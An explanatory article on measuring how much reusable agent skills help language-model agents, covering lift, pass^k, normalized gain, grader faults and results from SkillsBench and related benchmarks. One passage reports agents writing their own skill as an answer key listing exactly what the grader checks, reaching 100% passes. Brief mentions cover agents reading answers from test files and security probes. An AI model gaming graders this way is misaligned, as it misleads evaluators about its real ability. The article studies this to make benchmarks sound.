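# Benchmarking the reliability of reusable agent skills from execution trajectories

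## What a reusable agent skill is and what its reliability means

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent can load for a certain kind of task. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and call other programs. People write skills for jobs such as filling in PDF forms, analysing company filings or checking a program's dependencies for security holes. To benchmark a skill's reliability, an evaluator runs agents on a set of tasks, records each step they take, and counts how often they succeed with and without the skill.

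Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the agent skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a post that uses a PDF skill as its example. Claude could already interpret PDFs well but had little ability to manipulate them, for instance by filling in a form. The skill is a folder containing a main file called SKILL.md, two other text files (reference.md and forms.md), and a short Python script that lists all the form fields in a PDF. SKILL.md opens with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, puts almost no limits on the instructions but caps the description at 1,024 characters. The description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it, as in the sample "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs." The specification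 gives "Helps with PDFs." as an example of a poor description.

### What happens in a run

An agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and loads its skills. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses. At the start of a session, before the model receives the user's request, the harness searches certain directories for SKILL.md files and copies each skill's name and description into the model's context, the text the model works from. This takes up roughly 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The skill's instructions stay on disk.

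Whether a skill's instructions and bundled files are loaded usually depends on the model. According to the implementation guide from Agent Skills, the project that maintains the format, most harnesses have no keyword matching or other automatic trigger. The model has the skill's description in its context and either issues a command to read SKILL.md or doesn't. Many harnesses also let the user load a skill by typing its name. In the PDF example, the model reads SKILL.md, follows a pointer there to forms.md, reads that too, and can then run the Python script without loading the script's code or the PDF into its context. Opening or using the body of a skill during a run counts as an invocation.

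The agent then uses its tools until it submits a result. In ordinary use a person checks the filled-in form, but in a test a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the attempt passed. A program could open the finished PDF and compare every field with the correct value. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks built to measure what skills contribute, uses programs to grade every task. Each attempt starts in a fresh container (an isolated software environment with fixed files) and passes only if every check in a prepared test script succeeds. Such a fixed program is a deterministic grader, meant to give the same verdict each time it checks the same output.

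A few more terms recur from here on. A configuration is one particular pairing of a model and a harness, such as Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task. The trajectory is the step-by-step record of a run: messages, tool calls, outputs, changed files. The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader accepts, averaged over tasks:

pass rate = (1/T) × Σ (passes on task t ÷ runs of task t), summed over all T tasks.

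If an agent passes one task three times out of three and another once out of three, its pass rate is (1 + 1/3) ÷ 2, or about 67%. Averaging within each task first gives every task equal weight, however many times the evaluator ran it. Li and colleagues aim for three runs per task, which makes 261 runs with the skills and 261 without for each configuration.

Evaluators keep the trajectory because the pass rate uses only the verdict on the end product, and an agent can finish a run without the skill's instructions. A harness that follows the implementation guide will skip any skill whose description is missing. The model may never open the skill file. In a long session, the harness may shorten older messages to save space and delete the skill's instructions with them. Agent Skills warns that the agent then continues without the instructions and no error appears. In any of these cases, evaluators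 can learn little about the quality of the instructions from whether the run passed or failed.

### Skills, tools, prompts and trained abilities

Tools and prompts also change what an agent can do. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a command that writes a file. It does not specify what to do next, whereas a skill may direct the agent to use five tools in a certain order and check the result before continuing. A prompt is text that someone adds to the context for a particular task. A skill contains such text, but it is saved as files, can include code, and has a description that the model uses to choose it from dozens of others.

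A trained ability is stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Changing it takes more training, and nobody can copy it into another company's model. A skill is a folder that anyone can move from one model to another without changing the weights. In *Improving skill-creator*, a post about its tool for writing and testing skills, Anthropic notes, however, that a newer model may start to pass a skill's tests with the skill switched off, a sign that the skill's techniques may have become part of the model's default behaviour. Training can also make a model better at using skills in general. Li and colleagues point out that Claude models have been trained on the skill format, which may give them an edge on any benchmark that uses it.

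Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R) in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent skills. C is the applicability condition, a function that returns 1 if the skill suits the current observation and goal, and 0 otherwise. π is the policy, which maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and return values. They argue that a skill needs C to select itself, and that whatever called the skill needs T to determine when to resume.

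A real SKILL.md lacks some of the parts in this definition. The folder supplies a name, a description and a body of text. The description serves as C, but only once a model has interpreted it. The format has no field for T and no parameter list. Jiang and colleagues allow C and T to come from outside the skill. In practice, they come mostly from the language model, which works them out anew in every run. Much of a skill's reliability therefore depends on things outside the folder.

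### Where the format came from

The idea is older than language models. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has long used temporal abstraction, which treats a whole sequence of small actions as one choice. In the options framework that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published in 1999, an option consists of the set of states in which it may begin, a policy, and a condition for stopping. Jiang and colleagues model their own definition on it. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft with a language model. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Voyager proposed its own tasks, wrote code to carry them out, refined the code using feedback from the game, and added what worked to a library of skills.

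Anthropic published its skill folder format on 16 October 2025 and made it an open standard on 18 December. By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Microsoft's framework for building agents also supports SKILL.md folders. In *Agent Skills*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) liked how short the specification was but judged it "quite heavily under-specified". The specification defines what goes inside a skill folder, but not where the folder should be stored, how the harness should present it or what should make the model open it.

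The number of skills has grown much faster than anyone could test them. Li and colleagues counted about 2,014,000 published skills in 2026, up from about 37,000 in their January 2026 snapshot. The larger count consists of 1,773,213 skills from marketplaces, 234,896 directly from GitHub and similar sources, and 5,891 from partners. The researchers removed duplicates within each of these groups but not between them, so a skill that is both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice, and the number of distinct skills must be lower.

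Most of these skills are small. About 60% of the 767,430 folders the team could download contained a single file, so they had no separate script. The team also scored skills on a 12-point rubric for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average was 6.2. Because the rubric only assesses a skill as a document, a skill could score 12 and still make an agent worse at its job. Detecting this requires running agents with the skill.

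### Four meanings of "reliable"

Jiang and colleagues argue that skills are valuable more for their reliability than their convenience, because a skill that people have verified in several contexts should beat a plan the agent improvises, much as a tested library function beats code written on the spot. The analogy fits a skill's scripts better than its prose, because scripts execute as written, like library functions, while a language model interprets instructions afresh each time. They cite an early version of SkillsBench, in which skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that skills help on average, but it doesn't show that an agent with a skill behaves consistently, as most people would expect a tested function to. "Reliable" can mean at least four different things, which require different measurements.

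The usual measure of whether a skill helps on average is lift, the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it, on the same tasks and configuration. In the current version of SkillsBench, skills raise the average pass rate over 18 configurations from 33.9% to 50.5%. The Agent Skills format's own testing guide recommends the same comparison and also compares time and token use, since a skill that brings a small improvement but uses much more time or many more tokens may not be worth loading.

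A reliable skill should not break tasks the agent could already do, but an average can hide this breakage completely. If 100 tasks are each run once with a skill and once without, a skill that turns 12 failures into passes and changes nothing else has a lift of 12 points. A skill that turns 30 failures into passes and 18 passes into failures has the same lift, but it causes a serious problem for a team that depended on those 18 tasks. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had a lower pass rate with skills than without, though the drops were small, at most 7.4 points. Chance alone could account for some of them, since each task had 54 runs per condition (18 configurations with three runs each) and a 7.4-point drop is a difference of four runs.

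A pass rate doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts the same task. An agent with a 60% pass rate might always pass 60 tasks out of 100 and always fail the rest, or it might have a 60% chance of passing any task on each run. A user of the first agent can learn which tasks to give it, but a user of the second has to check every result. Evaluators distinguish the two by repeating runs and estimating pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all pass. Averaged across tasks, pass^3 is 60% for the first agent and about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) for the second.

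Anthropic presents scripts as a remedy here, arguing that code is deterministic and so makes the workflow "consistent and repeatable". This is true of the script itself, but the model still has to choose to run it, give it the right file and use the output sensibly, and any of these can vary from run to run. Li and colleagues set the models' temperature (the amount of randomness in their choice of words) to zero and used identical containers, but they caution that they could not remove all the variation.

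A skill's measured benefit may not hold in other settings. SkillsBench draws its skills from the top quarter of the quality range, with an average score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for published skills overall. SkillsBench rightly calls this an optimistic scenario, since someone who installs a random skill from a marketplace has little reason to expect the same improvement. Anthropic also warns that a skill that worked well last month may behave differently today, because the models and infrastructure around it change while the skill's folder stays the same.

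### Why a score belongs to a combination

A skill is a folder that has an effect only when a harness finds it and a model acts on it. Ding and colleagues observe that skill benchmarks therefore hold the agent and its tools fixed and vary only whether the skill is present. This isolates the skill's contribution, but only for that agent.

SkillsBench includes three models that Li and colleagues ran in two harnesses each, and the results show how much this matters.

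| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |

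Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in both harnesses, but with the same skills on the same tasks, its scores differed by eight points. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows nearly the same pattern. This suggests that the harnesses differ mainly in how well they get a skill to the model and keep it in use. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation less well because it started lower in Codex and nearly caught up once it had the skills. Three models are too few to confirm the explanation, but even for one model, no single figure would describe the lift from these skills in both harnesses.

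A skill also has no effect if the harness doesn't find it. The blog post *Agent Skills Standardized the File Format* (2026) gives the example of a skill called release-check in a shared project directory, .agents/skills. In mid-July 2026, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode and Gemini CLI searched that directory and found the skill, but Claude Code did not. An evaluator who tested release-check from there in Claude Code would measure a lift of about zero, however good the instructions were.

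## Choosing tasks and graders that can test a skill

An evaluator can test a skill on a fixed set of tasks that people have already built, such as the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. Alternatively, the evaluator can create new tasks based on the skill's stated capabilities, usually by having a language model write them.

A fixed set gives every model and harness the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare their scores. It is also built only once, so its builders can take the time to check each task carefully. But it may contain no task that calls for a particular skill, such as merging PDFs. *SkillLens*, an anonymous conference submission, criticizes fixed sets because a low lift may only mean that the tasks lie outside the skill's intended scope, or that the model was strong enough to pass them unaided. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by generating tasks, which is possible for any published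 skill. But if a model writes the tasks from the skill's own instructions, they will reflect the uses its author had in mind, and real users may ask for other things.

### How SkillsBench selected its tasks

Li and colleagues built a community of 1,400 members and interviewed more than 200 prospective task authors. Of the 400 tasks that 142 people submitted, the maintainers accepted 87 (22%). The accepted tasks cover eight domains, from media production (5 tasks) to software engineering (16). Specialists estimated that all but six would take a person at least an hour without AI.

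Each task has an instruction, a container, an oracle and a grader. A person writes the instruction, which gives the goal and never names a skill. The container holds the data and, in the with-skill runs, a folder of skills. The oracle is a reference solution that proves the task is solvable. The grader is a set of assertions about the agent's output, nearly always written for pytest, a Python testing tool. The agent sees neither the oracle nor the grader.

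Every submission had to pass four automated gates before a person reviewed it:

- The required files had to be present and in the right structure.
- The oracle had to pass every test.
- An AI-text detector, backed by a human label, had to find that a person wrote the instruction. Li and colleagues worry that model-written tasks carry the biases of the systems under test.
- The skills must not contain the solution.

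A maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each remaining task. Maintainers rejected toy data and contrived scenarios, looked for ways to cheat (such as reading the answers from the test files), and ran several agents with and without the skills. Li and colleagues don't report how many submissions failed at each stage, so it is unclear which checks filtered out the most.

SkillsBench's maintainers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and the contributors' checklist asks for tasks that are "significantly easier with Skills". This is sensible for a benchmark that compares configurations, since evaluators spend money on a task where nothing changes and learn little from it, but it raises the average lift. Suppose skills add 16 points on 100 candidate tasks and nothing on another 100. The average lift is 8 points, but it becomes 16 once the maintainers drop the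 second group. SkillsBench's average lift of 16.6 points is therefore an estimate for tasks that people chose because skills make a difference on them. The rule also removes tasks that agents already pass reliably, where a skill has the most room to lower the pass rate.

SkillsBench also provides two or more skills for 64 of its 87 tasks, so the pass rate on those tasks can't show which skill helped.

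### Keeping the answer out of the skill

In one SkillsBench task, the agent must find the stations at risk of flooding in a set of river measurements. The skill names the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses to estimate flood frequency, and gives the function calls that fit it. That knowledge would help with data from any river. A skill that listed the at-risk stations in this dataset would also raise the pass rate, but the test would measure only whether the agent can copy the answer.

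Li and colleagues saw this happen when they let agents write their own skills. For a task about repairing an unstable web page, the agent wrote its skill inside the same container that the grader would later inspect. The resulting skill was an answer key that named the faulty components, listed every page element the grader checked, and gave the order in which to fix them. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 100% with this skill and zero with the curated skill, which offers general guidance and measurement tools.

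SkillsBench has two defences against this. Contributors must take their skills from public repositories or write them from earlier experience in the field, independently of the task. An AI agent then checks each submission for task-specific file names, paths, identifiers and constants, the exact commands that solve the task, and expected outputs. The maintainers reject any task that fails.

The check should catch literal copying, but it is less suited to catching a skill that fits the grader without quoting it. When Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest lifts, they found skills that spell out the exact file format the grader inspects or the mathematical property it tests. Some of this is surely ordinary professional knowledge. But if the instruction leaves out a format requirement and the skill supplies it, the agent without the skill fails because it lacks information,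 not expertise. Li and colleagues also advise skill authors to "optimize for verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer", which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark meant to exclude answer keys.

### Tasks written from the skill

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the skill instead. They took 98 public software-engineering skills from a marketplace leaderboard and paired each with a real GitHub project, fixed at one version. A language model read each skill and wrote ten requirements for the project, each with its own acceptance criteria and meant to exercise a different aspect of the skill. A second prompt turned the criteria into pytest checks, which had to run the agent's code, not just search it for keywords. Four configurations attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, giving 98 × 10 × 4 = 3,920 pairs of runs. A run's score is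 the share of checks it passes.

The skills raised the average score from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no statistically detectable effect. This is surprising, because tasks written from a skill ought to favour it. One possible explanation is that the acceptance criteria already give the agent much of the information in the skill. The result doesn't contradict SkillsBench, which uses better skills on harder tasks and drops the tasks where skills make no difference.

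Whether a skill has "no detectable effect" depends heavily on the test that Han and colleagues used. If a skill does nothing, each of its ten differences is as likely to be positive as negative. The test computes the average difference under all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. A skill counts as helpful or harmful only if this share, the p-value, is below 0.05. Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so if a skill improves five requirements and leaves the other five unchanged, the p-value cannot fall below 2/2^5 = 0.0625, however large the improvements are. This limit matters because the two runs had identical results in 69% of the pairs, and it matters especially for a single configuration. A skill called pandas-dataframe-patterns raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 32 points without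 reaching significance. Han and colleagues say that their label "Ineffective" does not mean the effect is zero.

A benchmark can also find effects that aren't real. With a significance threshold of 0.05, 98 skills that did nothing could produce about five statistically significant results by chance, and Han and colleagues found six. Four of the six effects are under five points and deserve little confidence. The two large ones, a gain of 17.7 points and a loss of 17.0, are more believable because each had the same direction in all four configurations.

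The skill with the 17.7-point gain also shows what can go wrong when a model writes the tests from the skill. It teaches agents to use Viper, a library for reading a program's settings, and the requirements were written for that library. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, but only 20 of the 40 runs without the skill did. In the other 20, agents often wrote their own settings loaders, which passed the agents' tests but failed the benchmark's. Many of these loaders were probably defective, since some failed compilation checks. But Han and colleagues concede that their checks may favour particular implementations, and no human audit of the checks has been done yet.

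They also don't describe a reference solution that has to pass the checks, as the oracle in SkillsBench does. In 1,398 of the pairs, both runs passed and failed the same checks. Without a reference solution, it is hard to know whether the failed checks were difficult or impossible to pass.

*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents SkillTester, which compares what a skill's SKILL.md claims with what its files do, and creates tasks from both the claims and the discrepancies between them. To be included, a task needs a stated objective, an expected outcome and a criterion for passing, and it must be runnable both with and without the skill. These conditions make it possible to reach a verdict but don't ensure that it is correct.

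*SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillAudit also generates tasks to match a skill's capabilities and runs them in isolated environments. *SkillLens* describes a similar process in more detail. A language model reads SKILL.md and writes three scenarios. The agent sees only the business goal, not the scoring rubric or the expected results. The system also studies what the agent can do without the skill and adjusts the tasks around that limit, so that they separate runs with the skill from runs without it. This adjustment brings back the selection effect in SkillsBench.

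After the runs, SkillLens discards pairs in which an output can't be judged or the no-skill run had access to the skill. It also discards pairs in which the run with the skill timed out, but keeps those in which only the no-skill run did. This biases the results in the skill's favor, because if its instructions send the agent into a computation that never ends, that failure isn't counted.

### Fixed programs and model judges

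SkillsBench accepts only deterministic graders, so that a change in the score can't come from inconsistent grading. This limits the range of skills it can test. Han and colleagues, who also grade only with programs, left out skills for generative or subjective work. Testing a skill for writing clearer reports would need a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores an output. In SkillLens, programs first check that the two outputs are comparable, and a model judge then marks both against the same checklist.

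A model judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it can also misread one. Evaluators should therefore have people grade a sample of answers and report how often the grader agrees with them, whether the grader is a model or a fixed program. Ding and colleagues list grader reliability among the details that benchmark papers leave out.

A deterministic grader can be wrong in the same way every time. In one SkillsBench task, the agent calculates an object's mass from a 3D scan. An agent-written skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the runs that followed it failed. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well. The curated skill warns agents not to assume millimetres, which steers them to the reading the original grader accepted. Some of the curated skill's apparent benefit could have come from this match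 with the original grader.

Running the oracle would not have exposed the problem, because it shows only that one correct solution passes. The grader may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones. An evaluator can find such errors by giving the grader several correct solutions that use different methods, along with some deliberately faulty ones.

### Correct formulas that failed

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) gives the clearest example of how a faulty grader can affect a skill evaluation. Tank and Nama ran three configurations on 392 spreadsheet tasks taken from real questions on Excel forums, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries. The libraries came from skill-writing tools by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Tank and Nama themselves. The grader recalculated the formulas in the agent's workbook with the spreadsheet program Gnumeric and compared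 the results with the correct values. But Gnumeric could not evaluate some modern Excel functions or references to Excel tables, so a correct formula that used them came out wrong or empty, and the task counted as a failure.

In task 10452, the agent had to fill nine cells with the entries beginning with "PK". Without skills, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex used the INDEX and MATCH functions with a helper column, and the grader marked all nine cells correct. With the Anthropic library, it wrote a more compact formula using AGGREGATE. Gnumeric returned nine empty cells, so the grader marked all nine wrong and the task counted as a regression. When Tank and Nama opened the same file in a full spreadsheet engine, all nine values were correct.

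They then re-graded all 663 failed with-skill runs that had a formula in the graded cells. Of these, 226 (34%) were correct, 396 (60%) were wrong, and the full engine could not evaluate the other 41 (6%). They had to check the cells and not just the function names. On task 10452, the agent with Tank and Nama's own library also used AGGREGATE, but it anchored the range wrongly and left four cells empty, so the run still counted as a failure.

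| Model and harness | Source of skill library | Original pass rate | After re-grading | Runs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | Anthropic | 70.2% | 74.7% | 18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | OpenAI | 64.3% | 68.4% | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | Tank and Nama | 65.6% | 69.6% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | Anthropic | 67.6% | 78.6% | 43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | OpenAI | 66.6% | 79.1% | 49 |
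| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | Tank and Nama | 67.1% | 77.8% | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Anthropic | 81.1% | 84.9% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | OpenAI | 81.1% | 85.2% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Tank and Nama | 82.1% | 84.9% | 11 |

The error affected some configurations more than others. Re-grading raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores by about 11 to 13 points and the other two models' scores by about 3 to 5. Under the original grader, MiniMax-M2.7 with the Anthropic library scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini with any library. After re-grading, GPT-5.4-mini was ahead in every case. The order of the libraries also changed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the OpenAI library moved from last to first, though the gaps are small.

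The corrected figures cannot show how much the skills helped, because Tank and Nama re-graded only the runs with skills. GPT-5.4-mini's original pass rate was 65.8% without skills and 1.8 points higher with the Anthropic library. Subtracting 65.8% from the corrected 78.6% would give a gain of 12.8 points, but the 65.8% is uncorrected, and the agents without skills may also have written correct formulas that Gnumeric couldn't calculate. The re-grading also covered only failures, so it could raise a score but never lower one.

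The faulty grader also inflated the count of regressions. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to the grader rather than to the agent's work.

The 226 recovered runs show that the grader should have been checked. Their formulas were already correct, so an agent that checked them in Excel would have found nothing to fix. The runs therefore don't support the paper's view that skills should tell agents to check their outputs.

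### Covering everything the skill claims to do

A task set for one skill should start from its description. The sample PDF description in the Agent Skills specification makes three claims, so the set needs tasks on text extraction, form filling and merging. If all the tasks are about forms, a good score reveals nothing about merging. (Whether the runs actually exercise each of the skill's instructions is a separate matter, which requires the trajectories.)

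Each claim also needs difficult cases. Wang and colleagues use both common tasks, which represent the intended use, and edge tasks, where the right result may be an error message or a refusal. For the PDF skill, an edge task could supply a damaged file or a form with a missing field. SkillTester tests security separately, using probes that, for example, try to make the agent read files outside the skill's role or write a password into a log.

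Generated tasks can cover the claims, but they poorly reflect how often users make each kind of request. Han and colleagues acknowledge this about their own requirements. An evaluator who wants to predict the lift in daily use should therefore add requests from real users and keep those that agents already handle well without the skill.

The set must also include tasks on which the skill should not be used. Sun and colleagues test four kinds of request:

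- requests that have nothing to do with the skill
- requests for something unsafe or unauthorised
- requests that need a related ability the skill doesn't have
- requests that demand an impossible amount of work or resources

For the PDF skill, a request to edit a Word document would be a related task. It is a harder test than a question about the weather because the skill's description could plausibly lead the model to use the skill by mistake.

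An agent should complete such a task rather than refuse it if it could do so without the skill. For example, an agent with the PDF skill installed should still edit the Word document if it could do so before. The evaluator therefore has to record whether the agent opened the skill and whether it completed the task as well as it did without the skill.

Neither of the two large benchmarks provides this evidence. SkillsBench pairs each task with skills that people chose for it, and Han and colleagues loaded the skill by command in every with-skill run, so the model never had to decide whether the skill applied. *Skill-Use*, a benchmark cited in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), does examine triggering and operational boundaries across several harnesses.

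## Comparing runs with and without the skill

The evaluator has agents attempt every task with and without the skill, keeping the instruction, container, model, harness and grader the same. In SkillsBench's with-skill runs, the harness presents the skills in its usual way before the agent receives the instruction. BenchFlow, the program that manages the runs, deletes the container after each run, so nothing carries over to the next.

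Agents often pass without a skill, so someone who sees only the with-skill runs could easily credit the skill with every success. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, a paper about when an agent should load a skill, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra 240 logic and medical-calculation questions. The model attempted each question once with a relevant skill's text in its prompt and once without. It answered 227 questions (94.6%) correctly with the skills, but it also got 204 of those right without them. The skills turned 23 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 16 questions, or 6.7 percentage points.

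A comparison of runs with and without a skill is reliable only if the runs are otherwise closely matched. Li and colleagues found that pass rates fell when agents wrote their own skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, however, the agent wrote the skill and solved the task within the same trial. On one task it had already produced a correct 3D file in a temporary folder, but the log ends while it was still writing SKILL.md. That failure came from the extra work of writing the skill, not from the skill's content.

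In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents wrote the skills beforehand, but the skills don't appear in 10 of the 12 trajectories that the team audited. The team chose trajectories with extreme results, so the share without any mention of the skills may be lower overall. Still, an agent can't follow bad advice in a skill it never reads, so some other difference between the conditions probably contributed to the drop in pass rate.

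Even a careful comparison changes more than the advice an agent gets, because adding a skill also lengthens the context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra text alone might account for part of the improvement. They suggest a control in which agents get random or irrelevant text of the same length, but they have not yet run it.

### Lift and normalized gain

Lift is a simple subtraction, so it takes no account of how much room there was to improve. An agent that passes 95% of tasks without a skill can gain at most 5 points. SkillsBench therefore also reports normalized gain, a measure that it takes from Richard Hake's 1998 study of physics teaching:

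g = (pass rate with the skill − pass rate without it) ÷ (1 − pass rate without it)

In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 went from 51.5% to 67.3%, a lift of 15.8 points out of a possible 48.5, so g is 32.6%. MiniMax M2.7 went from 18.1% to 34.9% in the same harness, a slightly larger lift of 16.8 points, but its g was only 20.5% because it had much more room to improve.

Normalized gain can be misleading near the top of the scale. An agent that goes from 98% to 99% has a g of 50%, although it passes only one more task in a hundred. If it drops to 97%, g is −50%. The formula also treats every remaining failure as fixable. If some tasks are impossible, or the grader rejects correct answers, the real room for improvement is smaller. Li and colleagues advise reading g alongside the lift, which seems right. Reporting both pass rates lets readers calculate either one.

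Neither measure includes cost. With skills, the average cost of a Claude Opus 4.7 run rose from $5.21 to $6.74 in Claude Code but fell from $10.99 to $6.37 in OpenHands. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than twice as many tokens with skills as without.

### A success rate without a comparison

Papers sometimes report only how often agents succeed with a skill. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft library of more than 450 skills for common Windows applications. Each skill links a user goal, such as applying a format in Word, to a graph of the clicks, keystrokes or scripts that achieve it, rather than using a SKILL.md folder. The team tested the library on around 1,000 tasks, sampled from about 200,000 that it had made by chaining skills together. The average success rate was 76.4%, as judged by GPT-5 with people screening its verdicts.

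This figure shows that the recorded procedures usually work on tasks made from those same procedures. It doesn't show how much they help, because the test didn't include the same agent running without them. Chen and colleagues compare the result with other systems, including OpenAI's Operator, which had a success rate 3.6 times lower on the same tasks. But Operator is a different agent, and it had to work out the steps itself.

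The paper also includes a proper comparison of runs with and without the skill library, using 153 tasks from WindowsAgentArena, an existing benchmark. Here the agent had to find and choose skills on its own. With GPT-5 as the planner, it passed 34.6% of the tasks without the library and 50.3% with it, a gain of 15.6 points. The gain was 8.5 points with GPT-4o and 5.2 with Qwen3-VL-32B. The 57.5% in the paper's abstract is the best of three attempts, so it isn't comparable with the GPT-5 pass rates above.

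An absolute success rate can be very misleading. For example, the Excel skills succeeded on 100% of the tasks made from them, but the agent passed only 6 of the 24 Excel tasks in WindowsAgentArena.

### What SkillsBench found

SkillsBench measured an average improvement of 16.6 points with skills (from 33.9% to 50.5%) across 9,396 runs, and an average normalized gain of 25.5%. Figures in older papers differ slightly because earlier versions of the benchmark had 86 tasks and seven configurations.

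Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The table lists the 12 models that Li and colleagues ran only in OpenHands.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Lift (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 | 31.0% |
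| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 | 23.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

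The starting pass rate does not predict the lift well. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both started at about 33%, but Kimi gained 7 points more. Chen and colleagues found that better models benefited more from their library, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's low lift fits that pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash do not fit it, because they had the two highest pass rates in the table without skills but two of the three smallest lifts.

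Chance is unlikely to explain why all 18 lifts are positive, but it could explain the smallest one. Li and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for each pass rate. Their formula gives Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite intervals of about 12% to 20% without skills and about 15% to 25% with them, which overlap considerably. An interval for the lift itself would be more useful, but calculating it requires the paired results.

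The published pass rates seem to include partial credit for some runs, although the paper describes each run as a pass or fail. It counts only 31.3% of runs as fully solved without skills and 47.7% with them, both below the published pass rates. Counting only fully solved runs hardly changes the lift, which is then 16.4 points.

A larger concern is that the lift is spread unevenly over tasks. The ten tasks with the largest lifts improved by 67 points on average and contribute 7.7 points of the 16.6-point average lift. The other 77 tasks, including the 13 whose pass rate fell with the skill, improved by about 10 points on average.

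| Domain | Lift (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
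| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think that skills help most in domains where models saw little specialised procedure in training. This is plausible, but a few tasks strongly affect the domain averages. In cybersecurity, skills raised the pass rate by 18.9 points on average. It rose by 81.5 points on an intrusion-detection task and 59.3 on a dependency audit, but fell by an average of 1.7 points on the other five tasks. Someone choosing a skill for security work would therefore learn more from the individual tasks than from the average. In software engineering, a single task about replaying a language model's cache went from 1.9% to 94.4% and accounted for half of the domain's gain.

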